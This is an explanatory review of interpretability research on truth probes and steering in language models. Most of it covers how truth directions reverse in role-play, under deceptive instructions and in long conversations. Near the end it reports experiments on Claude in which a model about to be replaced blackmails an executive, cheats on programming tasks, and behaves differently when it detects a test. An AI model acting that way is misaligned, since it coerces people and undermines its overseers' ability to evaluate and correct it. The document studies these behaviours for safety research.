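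Even if the gap is real, the probe may not be detecting a belief. To answer the prompt correctly, the model has to assume that smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe that recovers this has found an assumption the prompt supplied. When the model answers from common sense instead, it fails the task, but its answer may be closer to what it believes about smoking than the probe's output is.

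## How directions change with context

Poulis and colleagues found that just asking a model to judge a statement rotated the truth direction by almost 90 degrees, but they fitted a new direction for each kind of prompt. Someone monitoring a model would have to fit a direction in advance and rely on it through long conversations. If the direction stops separating true statements from false ones, the monitor will give wrong readings without warning.

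### A reversal on "opposite day"

Researchers tested this on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight chat model from Google. They assembled yes-no questions and put each one in a prompt, followed by either "Yes" or "No". The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions, so detecting the word "Yes" would not help identify factual answers. The researchers then used logistic regression to fit a direction that separates factual answers from non-factual ones. At first, the prompt contained nothing before the question.

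To see how the direction performs in other contexts, they used a margin. If $s(h)$ is the probe's score for an activation, the margin over $N$ questions is

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[s(h_i^{\text{factual}}) - s(h_i^{\text{non-factual}})\big]$$

A positive margin means factual answers score higher on average, and a negative one means the direction has reversed. Adding the same amount to every score leaves $M$ unchanged, which is useful because one of the tested conversations lowered the scores of both right and wrong answers.

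Next, they told the model that it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of every real answer. After a few turns the margin was negative, so "Yes" scored higher than "No" as an answer to "Is the Earth larger than the sun?" The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. Qwen3 14B showed the same reversal, though less cleanly.

In an empty prompt, the factual answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so the direction could represent either. Its change with context therefore doesn't show that the model now represents falsehoods as true. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this overlap "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1), which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival on every trial.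 A truth probe fitted only on ally trials then had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the last layer.

That looks like a model that has hidden the truth, but on rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. The same scores therefore give

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = 0.994$$

The probe almost perfectly detected the answer the model was supposed to give. When Jayabahu fitted another probe on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label, it reached 1.000 on the same rival activations. The true bit could therefore be decoded from those activations, although the probe may only have detected a copy of it from the prompt.

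The researchers working on Gemma 3 used a similar remedy, refitting their direction on empty and opposite-day prompts together and always labelling answers by whether they were actually true. This should remove any direction that only tracks the answer the model has been told to give.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The refitted direction still reversed in ordinary conversation. In one test, the user and the model talked about whether the model was conscious. In another they talked about chakras, which are energy centres in the body according to some spiritual traditions. By the end of each conversation, the margin on questions about its topic was negative, while the margin on general facts was still positive. The model's own answers followed the same pattern:

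| Questions | Accuracy in an empty prompt | Accuracy after the conversation on that topic |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% (both conversations) |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because whether a language model is conscious is disputed, and "accuracy" on those questions means agreement with the answers the researchers chose. The original direction, fitted without opposite day, gave similar results. Reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

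CCS, which finds a truth direction without using labels, did no better. In 70 of 100 runs, it found a direction that correctly classified at least 90% of general facts in a new prompt. After a conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance, even on general facts.

Most of the conversations were scripts that someone else had written and Gemma only read. Similar reversals appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation, so they don't depend on whether the model chose what to say. In another test, two copies of the model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin switched back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for.

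Fiction changed the margin far less than the conversation did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin on questions about its subject, and a story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed it somewhat more.

The researchers also tried to undo the chakras reversal by adding one exchange in which the user says the model is being evaluated and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakras moved much of the way back, but not far enough to separate right answers from wrong ones. Unexpectedly, the margin on general facts fell, even though the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

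All these readings come from activations recorded after the answer, so they can't have influenced it. To test steering, the researchers fitted a separate direction to activations from just before the answer, to predict whether the answer should be "Yes". In an empty prompt, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, adding the same direction made it more likely to answer "No". On the consciousness questions, however, steering worked in roughly the same way before and after the conversation. A steering vector that keeps its effect through one long conversation may therefore reverse in another.

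### Instructions to deceive

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether statements were true. The prompt told the model to answer honestly, told it to be deceptive and answer incorrectly, or didn't mention honesty. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 97% of the time under the honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Other models followed the deceptive instruction less closely, and Mistral-7B still answered 92% correctly when told to deceive.

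Long and colleagues trained separate probes for each instruction to predict the answer the model was supposed to give. The probes worked well under all three instructions, and their accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. Long and colleagues concluded that the model retains the factual information and lies by changing its choice of word in later layers.

The first conclusion follows, because a model told to deceive is being told to give the opposite of the true answer, and flipping the probe's sign therefore turns it into a truth probe. The second doesn't follow, because each instruction had its own probe, so the results don't show whether the direction from the honest prompt would have kept its meaning or reversed under the deceptive one.

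They also used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Average feature activity differed sharply between the deceptive and honest instructions, especially in layers 10 to 16 of Llama, but was nearly the same for the honest and neutral instructions.

Long and colleagues interpret this as a reorientation of truth, but each average combines true and false statements. If true and false statements swapped places in a balanced set, the average would stay the same, while a feature that responded to the word "dishonest" in the prompt would change it. The comparison may therefore be detecting the instruction. Long and colleagues also report individual features that are active under one instruction and suppressed under the other, but a feature that detected the instruction would behave the same way.

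### Premises that should and should not matter

A truth probe's output should change when the context supplies relevant information. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes factual correctness from faithfulness to a supplied text, where following a false premise can be correct. Some contexts should therefore change the output of a good probe for faithfulness but not that of a good probe for facts.

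Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether truth readings respond sensibly to premises. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The prompt first states that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is a winter month there, and then proposes "December" or "June" as the answer. The premises should raise the probe's probability for December and lower it for June.

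In Llama2-7b, a logistic regression probe trained without premises gave answers an average probability of 0.50 when no premise was present. The average rose to 0.78 for answers that the premises supported and fell to 0.24 for answers they contradicted.

The trouble was that irrelevant premises also moved the readings. Schouten and colleagues compared the two effects for each answer $h$, using a relevant premise $q$ and an unrelated one $q'$:

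$$E = \frac{|p(h;q') - p(h)|}{|p(h;q) - p(h)|}$$

A score of 0 means the unrelated premise had no effect, and a score of 1 means it moved the reading as far as the relevant premise did. The same probe scored 0.90 for unrelated sentences and 1.04 for strings of random characters. These scores ignore the direction of each change, so irrelevant text may have pushed some readings up and others down. Fitting the probe on examples with premises lowered the scores to 0.58 and 0.52, but irrelevant text still moved the readings about half as far as relevant premises did.

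Schouten and colleagues also tested prompts that called the premises incorrect. If the model relied only on the prompt, the premises should no longer raise the reading for December. The reading should stay near 0.78 if the model relied only on its own knowledge of the premises. The average was 0.59, so the probe's readings reflected both the prompt and the model's knowledge. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, another open model, instruction tuning shifted the readings towards accepting the prompt's assertions. The reading for a later statement may therefore depend on something the model is only assuming.

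An experiment on Llama2-13b tested whether the direction plays a part in inference. It shifted the premises' activations towards "false" along the direction, then used the same direction to estimate the probability that a proposed answer was true. This probability fell by up to about ten percentage points for answers the premises supported and rose for answers they contradicted. Both would have fallen if the later activation had merely copied the shift. The edit could also have produced this pattern by garbling the premises, since both probabilities would return towards 0.50 without usable premises. One reason to doubt this is that equally large shifts had a smaller effect along the logistic regression direction than along the difference of means. The results are decent evidence that the model uses the direction for some of the inference, but a ten-point change leaves most of it unexplained.

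Truth directions also seem to turn further when the context conflicts with a model's knowledge. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the difference in activations between true and false completions, with and without context. In four models, the differences with and without context were nearly at right angles in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers. The remaining angle was larger when the context contradicted what the model had learned than when it agreed. However, Adarsh et al. produced the completions by telling the model to support or refute each statement, so the measured differences may partly encode that instruction.

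### Three explanations of the reversals

The reversals in conversation could mean that the direction never represented truth, that it represents truth within the role the model is playing, or that the model's belief changed.

*The direction never represented truth.* On this view, the direction tracks something that usually accompanies truth, but the two stop occurring together during the conversation. There is good evidence that many published probes have this problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to answer in square brackets. They compared a wrong answer in square brackets with the correct answer in round brackets. A probe fitted to simple true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.07 for distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, and a version adapted to chat prompts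 had 0.105. Both almost always gave a higher score to the answer that obeyed the formatting rule.

Von Klinski and colleagues then added training examples in which the prompt requires the wrong answer but the labels are still based on the truth. The new probe reached 1.000 on the bracket test. It also worked when the model played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Its AUROC was 0.976 on Llama when the true answer and the character's false answer were both placed under the character's prompt, and at least 0.900 across three models, including Gemma 3 27B.

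This is puzzling because the added examples closely resemble opposite-day prompts, and the Gemma 3 direction fitted with opposite-day prompts still reversed in the chakras conversation, so obedience to instructions can't be the whole explanation. The two probes also differed in their other training data and in where they read activations. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions with a character described at the start, and left long conversations to future work. Running their probe on the chakras conversation would be an obvious next step.

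Agreement with the user is another candidate. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected cases where Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer to match that of a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these cases, but a probe trained on all the types of truth and lying together did well. Part of the gap comes from chat training, since similar probes transferred better in the base model (0.74) than in the chat model (0.62). However, a probe with an AUROC near 0.5 is close to guessing, so these results don't show the reversal seen in the Gemma 3 conversations.

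*The direction represents truth within a role.* The researchers who ran the Gemma 3 conversations favour this explanation. It accounts for the switching between the two sides of the argument, the similar effect of scripts the model didn't write, and the weak effect of stories, which don't give the model a role to play. A model can also represent more than one point of view at once. Schouten and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Wentao Zhu and colleagues decoded both a story character's mistaken belief and the correct one from a model's activations.

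But a direction that tracked the answer the model was about to give would produce the same results whenever the role changed the answers. Von Klinski and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by giving the model a character who privately holds a false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", and might or might not say so. If probes tracked what is true for the character, their AUROC for the real truth should fall towards 0. It did for only one of the earlier probes and stayed above 0.6 for the rest. This is evidence against the role explanation, but it isn't decisive, because one sentence about Nora may not make a model adopt a role as fully as a long conversation does.

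One possible explanation is that the model's belief changed. A conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't change the standing beliefs that Chalmers places there, but it could change the model's judgement while the conversation lasts. The argument between two copies makes this unlikely as a general explanation, since something that switches with every speech hardly counts as a belief. The partial recovery after one critical exchange also suggests that the change was shallow.

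In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters and measured its truth readings for false claims that people believed at the time. On a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1, fine-tuning the model on 300 in-character answers raised the readings for these claims by only 0.05. Prompting it to play a character also had little effect on the readings, although the model identified itself as the character every time.

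They then made the model assert such a claim and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned characters defended their period's false beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for period beliefs still considered true. The characters used the false claims in later reasoning 35% of the time.

Training on bad medical advice can make a model broadly malicious, an effect called emergent misalignment. In one such model, false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the truth scale. The model defended 56% of a wider set of false claims and reasoned from 82% of them. So the two measures can detect something closer to a changed belief, and they showed little sign of one in ordinary role-play. But Sturgeon and colleagues did not test long conversations either.

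I think the first explanation is right for many of the older probes, and the role explanation is the best available one for the chakras reversal. The evidence for the role explanation is thin, because it comes from a handful of conversations and no one has yet separated what the character believes from the answer the role requires.

### An experiment to separate them

Researchers would first fit a new direction on prompts in which the truth, the character's view and the required answer vary independently. For example, a character who believes in chakras would sometimes have to state that view and sometimes its opposite. Researchers would label each example by whether its claim is true, then apply the direction, unchanged, to a long conversation about chakras that was not used to fit it. They would also apply the old direction from empty prompts, including at points where the character has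 to say the opposite of what it believes.

Then they would end the role without saying which of its claims were false, and give the model a decision that depends on them. It might have to tell someone with chest pain whether to call an ambulance or see a chakra healer. If the old direction tracked the required answer, the explanations would predict:

| Explanation | Old direction when the character must contradict its own view | New direction | Advice after the role ends |
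|---|---|---|---|
| Never represented truth | Matches the required answer | Correct | Ambulance |
| Truth within the role | Matches the character's view | Correct | Ambulance |
| Belief changed | Matches the character's view | Reversed | Healer |

Even if the new direction reversed, that wouldn't show that the belief had changed, because fitting might have missed another feature that usually goes with truth. Von Klinski and colleagues ran into this problem with Gemma 4 31B, where one earlier probe passed all three of their tests for such features almost perfectly but had an AUROC of 0.171 when the model played a character. The model's advice is a check that doesn't depend on any probe. To connect the new direction to the advice, researchers would have to push the activation for the claim about chakras along that direction and see whether the advice changes.

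## What changes when a direction is steered or removed

To find out whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers have to change the activation and run the later layers. A probe can't show this, because whether the information is used depends on those layers. Ablating a direction tests whether it is necessary for an answer, and steering along it tests whether it is sufficient.

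Both tests need a comparison, usually with a random direction of the same size, because almost any large change to a network does some damage. It also helps if the hypothesis predicts exactly what the output should become. Many kinds of damage can make a model worse at its task, but few will produce the specific new answer the researchers predicted.

### Readable information that the model may not need

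An early experiment on grammar showed that how easily information can be read from a model's representations can be a poor guide to how much the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT needs grammatical information, such as a word's part of speech, to predict words. BERT is a language model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text.

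Removing one direction is rarely enough to erase a property, because a new probe can often find the same information along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a probe, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until a new probe did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction step. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

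| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
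| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but erasing them did no harm. Erasing parts of speech did far more harm than removing random directions. A sixth property, the grammatical relation between words, took 738 directions to erase. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions was almost as destructive, so we can learn little about grammar from that result. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and the harm done by erasing the property, although six properties are too few to rule one out.

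The result for phrase boundaries is weaker than it first appears. BERT was right 94% of the time because its input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy before any erasure was 57.7%. Erasing phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points and erasing phrase ends by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. BERT therefore seems to make some use of phrase boundaries when it predicts a hidden word. Elazar and colleagues also erased the information just before the output, so earlier layers may already have used it.

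Erasing a property can also erase whatever correlates with it. The researchers checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retraining the output step. Word prediction recovered for every property except grammatical relations. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because supplying the labels and retraining also improved the unedited model by three or four points.

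### Editing the board in Othello

The clearest case of a model using what a probe reads comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to keep track of the discs' current colours, which may have changed several times.

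In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the model never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

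They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but a small non-linear network was wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. To test whether the model used this information, they chose a square and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's reading for that square changed. They repeated the edit in five successive layers, because later layers also draw on activations from before the edit and can partly undo it.

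The test is demanding because it scores the model's full set of predicted moves. Changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal. If the altered board allows eight moves, the researchers take the model's top eight predictions and count the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move included takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means about one wrong move in 17 cases.

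The edit worked even better on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised the legal moves for these boards, so it must have computed them from the edited representation.

Li and colleagues also measured how much each square affected a predicted move by changing the squares' representations one at a time and recording how far the move's probability fell. For the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. For a model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play.

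The probe that worked was non-linear, so these results did not yet involve a direction. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong property, disc colour. The model predicts moves for both players, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and no weighted sum of "mine" and "whose turn it is" can express that rule. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate.

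With these probes, adding a vector at each layer was enough to change the board. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to flip a disc cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the non-linear method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc cut it from 2.73 to 0.02. Adding a random vector would be very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a board with one disc changed, so these results provide much of the evidence that a random-direction control would.

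The model can sometimes find legal moves without first working out the whole board. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board correctly, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when few squares are empty, a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. But editing the model's representation of the board still worked late in the game, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

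The Othello directions come close to working like beliefs. They are accurate, and they guide the model toward legal moves. Editing them has the effect a false belief would, since the model then plays moves that are legal on the edited board rather than the real one. But each direction represents one particular fact, such as who owns the disc on C4, while a truth direction would have to mark statements as true whatever they are about. The Othello results show that transformers can use linear representations of facts, but they leave open whether language models use a general marker for truth.

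### Making a model treat false statements as true

Before testing a truth direction by steering, Marks and Tegmark used patching to decide where to steer. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then copied in activations, one token and one layer at a time, from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Three groups of activations affected the answer. The first was at the city's name, and the second was at the end of the prompt and already encoded the answer "TRUE". They steered the third group, which was at the statement's last word and full stop and seemed to summarise the whole statement.

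Their test used Spanish translations, such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'". They added the truth direction to false statements and subtracted it from true ones. Let $D$ be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), with $D^+$ for true statements, $D^-$ for false ones and $D^-_*$ for false ones after steering. The size of the effect is

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{D^-_* - D^-}{D^+ - D^-}$$

A normalised indirect effect (NIE) of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones. If $D^+$ is 0.6, $D^-$ is −0.4 and steering raises $D^-$ to 0.4, the NIE is 0.8. The formula for making true statements look false has the same form.

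| Direction fitted on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
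| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction fitted only on sentences about cities can change how a model judges Spanish vocabulary. In the first version of Marks and Tegmark's study, on LLaMA-13B, the best direction moved the average answer for true statements from TRUE with 77% probability to FALSE with 92%. The normalized indirect effect was 1.41, so the model rejected these true statements more firmly than it rejected real falsehoods. A shift that large may take activations outside the range that ordinary statements produce.

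Logistic regression and the difference of means classify the Spanish statements about equally well, but on the 13-billion-parameter model their effects differ greatly. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the difference of means finds directions more involved in producing the output. Part of the gap could come from how they scaled the vectors, however. They made each vector just long enough to move the average false statement to the average true one on the probe's own score. For probe weights $w$ and a difference of means $v$, that gives

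$$\theta = \frac{w \cdot v}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

This is the part of $v$ that lies along $w$, so it is shorter than $v$ unless the two are parallel. At an angle of 60 degrees, it would be half as long. Steering with the logistic regression probe therefore changed the model's activations by a smaller amount, as well as in a different direction. On the larger model, the two methods had more similar effects.

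Classification accuracy was a poor predictor of steering effects in another comparison too. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements made probes better at classifying Spanish translations, but on the 13-billion-parameter model it reduced the effect of steering with the difference of means from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements and from 0.79 to 0.53 for true ones. Marks and Tegmark have no explanation for this.

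The last row of the table is the hardest result to reconcile with the belief reading. Its direction comes from the likelihood probes, which were generally bad at telling true statements from false ones, yet steering with it worked fairly well. The paper reports that truth and likelihood almost coincide on the Spanish statements (the correlation is 0.95), so steering towards "likely" could make the model treat a false translation as correct without changing any representation of truth. The directions fitted on cities and their negations had larger effects, which suggests that likelihood does not explain everything. Steering negated translations would be a better test, because there the correlation is −0.89 and the two accounts predict opposite effects.

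Every output in this experiment was a TRUE or FALSE label, so the direction might matter only when a prompt asks whether a statement is true. A belief should also affect advice, plans and conclusions drawn from the statement. Schouten and colleagues' experiment with shifted premises is some evidence of a wider role, but the effect was small.

### Splitting a truth direction into features

Steering along a whole direction doesn't show which parts of it the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Devesh Tiwari and colleagues split a truth direction into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Long and colleagues used to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features:

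$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$, and $f_i$ measures how active the feature is on the current input. Tiwari and colleagues used a published autoencoder with 16,384 features for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The autoencoder loses some information, since its reconstructions have an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the real activations.

The autoencoder also splits a probe's score into parts:

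$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

A feature thus contributes to the score only if it is active and its direction lines up with the probe's.

The task also came from Long and colleagues. The prompt gave Gemma a statement and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe was the general truth direction $t_G$ from *Truth is Universal*. It separated true from false statements in these prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and separately by the gradient of the logit margin, which measures how much a tiny change in a feature's activity would change the margin between "True" and "False".

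Only 2 of the 16 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 16 with the largest gradients, and the top 200 in each ranking had 22 features in common. Both overlaps are far larger than chance would give (0.02 and 2.4), but most of the top features appear on only one list.

Next they removed sets of features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ for each one, and counted how often the answer changed. To get larger sets of shared features, they looked further down both rankings. Every output remained a valid "True" or "False". The results below are for sets of 16 features, apart from the first row:

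| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% | |
| Features contributing most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The proportion of changed answers rose to 27% with 54 shared features, compared with 6% for features that only the probe ranked highly and 1% for random ones. The gap was smaller for sets of 16. It was smaller still when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, where shared features changed 12.2% of answers and probe-only features changed 8.5%. The effect of shared features peaked at 31% with 96 features and fell to 10% with all 126, because the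 lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the shape of a probe's weights doesn't reveal which features drive the output. Their evidence supports this, but the table's second row limits the conclusion. They chose the 16 features in that row by how much each one contributes to the probe's score, taking its activity into account. Removing them changed the probe's reading more than removing any other set, and changed almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. If a feature points the same way as the probe but is nearly always inactive, removing it usually changes nothing. So the problem lies mainly in judging features by their direction alone, and the information the probe reads seems to affect the output.

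The edit lowered Gemma's accuracy from 40.3% to 33.0%. Because the prompt asked for wrong answers, this means Gemma followed the instruction slightly more often and answered truthfully less often. Out of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, partly because Gemma had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times.

A fall of 7.3 points is about 58 answers, so about 74 of the 90 changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and about 16 did the reverse. At least 70 of the changes were therefore on true statements that Gemma had called true. There were at most 322 such statements, so the edit changed more than a fifth of them. It changed no more than about 4% of the false statements that Gemma had called true. We would expect this pattern if the shared features carry evidence that a statement is true. But Gemma may already have been close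 to answering "False" on these true statements, because the prompt told it to, in which case any push in that direction would have changed its answers.

Removing the whole truth direction at layer 20 left 82% of answers unchanged. Gemma may have represented the same information along other directions, or the instruction may have determined many answers by itself. Either way, the direction affects the output but doesn't determine most individual answers. The study covers one model, one layer and one kind of prompt, so the proportions could be quite different with others.

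### Steering Claude's representations of tests and emotions

Developers have also steered much larger models and studied behaviour more complicated than a choice between two words. Researchers have found that whether a chat model refuses a harmful request depends on a direction in its activations. One of Anthropic's experiments on its Claude models concerned the model's representation of being tested, which is close to a belief.

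Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports Anthropic's finding that some features in the model grew stronger during training, including ones for "fake or suspicious content". These features were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When Anthropic suppressed them, the model mentioned much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

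This result is expected if the features represent the belief "this is a test" and the model behaves better when it has that belief. But Hua mentions in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the features included one for AI safety. Suppressing that topic could make a model behave worse without changing whether it believes it is in a test. The researchers also steered with directions that come closer to the belief itself, taken from pairs of sentences that called a scenario real or fictional. To separate the two explanations, one could add the "test" direction during ordinary use and see whether the model becomes more careful, then do the same with a direction for AI safety as a topic.

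A model can recognise a test without behaving very differently. In its assessment of the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that awareness of being evaluated has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a larger set of steering experiments. For each of 171 emotion words, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt that emotion. They then extracted a vector for each emotion from the model's activations on the stories. Each vector also became active on passages in other documents that matched its emotion. The "afraid" vector became more active as the dose of painkiller a user claimed to have taken became more dangerous, although the wording hardly changed.

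Most of the evidence from reading alone is weak. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that averages of fixed word vectors, which involve no language model, also separate the emotions and carry over to new topics. They did so even when the stories didn't name the emotion, because stories about fear contain many other words that go with fear. The comparison used new stories, since Anthropic hasn't released its own. Word averages can't explain the painkiller result, where the words stay nearly the same. They also have no bearing on steering, which makes the steering results especially important.

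In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found out about an executive's affair. It used blackmail 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The two vectors had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that had no honest solution. A moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair and so lose its leverage.

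Anthropic's account of the study gives no results for random directions, so it doesn't show how often steering with a random vector of the same size would lead to blackmail. The results for "desperate" and "calm" partly make up for this, because the first raised the blackmail rate and the second lowered it, and general damage to the model would be unlikely to do both. Similarly, when the model chose between two activities, steering with pleasant emotions as it read an option made it more likely to prefer that option.

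These results are good evidence that the model uses the emotion vectors, but they don't show that the vectors represent decisions. The model could have learned from human writing that desperate characters are more likely to blackmail, and could act on that without having a separate direction for "I will blackmail". Anthropic also found that the "desperate" vector's activation rose during an unsteered run as the model reasoned its way towards blackmail. This is consistent with the vector influencing the decision, but the threatening situation could have raised both the activation and the chance of blackmail.

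The strength of steering also affects what a result shows. Subtracting the "calm" vector produced outbursts in capital letters about blackmail or death, unlike the model's usual writing. An effect at that strength shows what the vector can do to the model, but it may be weak evidence about the effects of the smaller changes that occur along that direction in an ordinary run.

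## Interventions that create their own effects

Editing a direction can change a model's output through a mechanism that isn't active in ordinary runs. So even when the output changes as researchers predicted, the result doesn't by itself show that the model ordinarily uses that direction. This can happen even when the edit is small and the text afterwards looks normal. The risk is greater when researchers chose the direction by searching for the one that changes the output most.

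### A network with three units

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda give a minimal example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Their network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units and outputs a weighted sum of them:

$$x \;\to\; (x,\, 0,\, x) \;\to\; 0\cdot x + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x$$

The first unit varies with the input, but its output weight is zero. The second has the largest output weight, but its value is zero for every input. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

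Suppose we want the network to treat an input of 1 as if it were 5. The two activations are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$. Patching the third unit gives $(1,0,5)$ and an output of 5, as we would expect. Now patch only along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which leaves the third unit alone. The two activations lie at $1/\sqrt2$ and $5/\sqrt2$ along $v$, so the patch adds $(4/\sqrt2)\,v = (2,2,0)$:

$$(1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1), \qquad 0\cdot3 + 2\cdot2 + 1\cdot1 = 5$$

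The output is again 5, although the third unit still holds the old value of 1. The change came through the second unit, which never varies in ordinary runs.

A patch along a direction works only if the two inputs differ along it and moving along it affects the output. Here $v$ gets the first property from one unit and the second from another. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit causally disconnected and the second dormant. Patching either unit alone does not change the output.

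### Distributed alignment search

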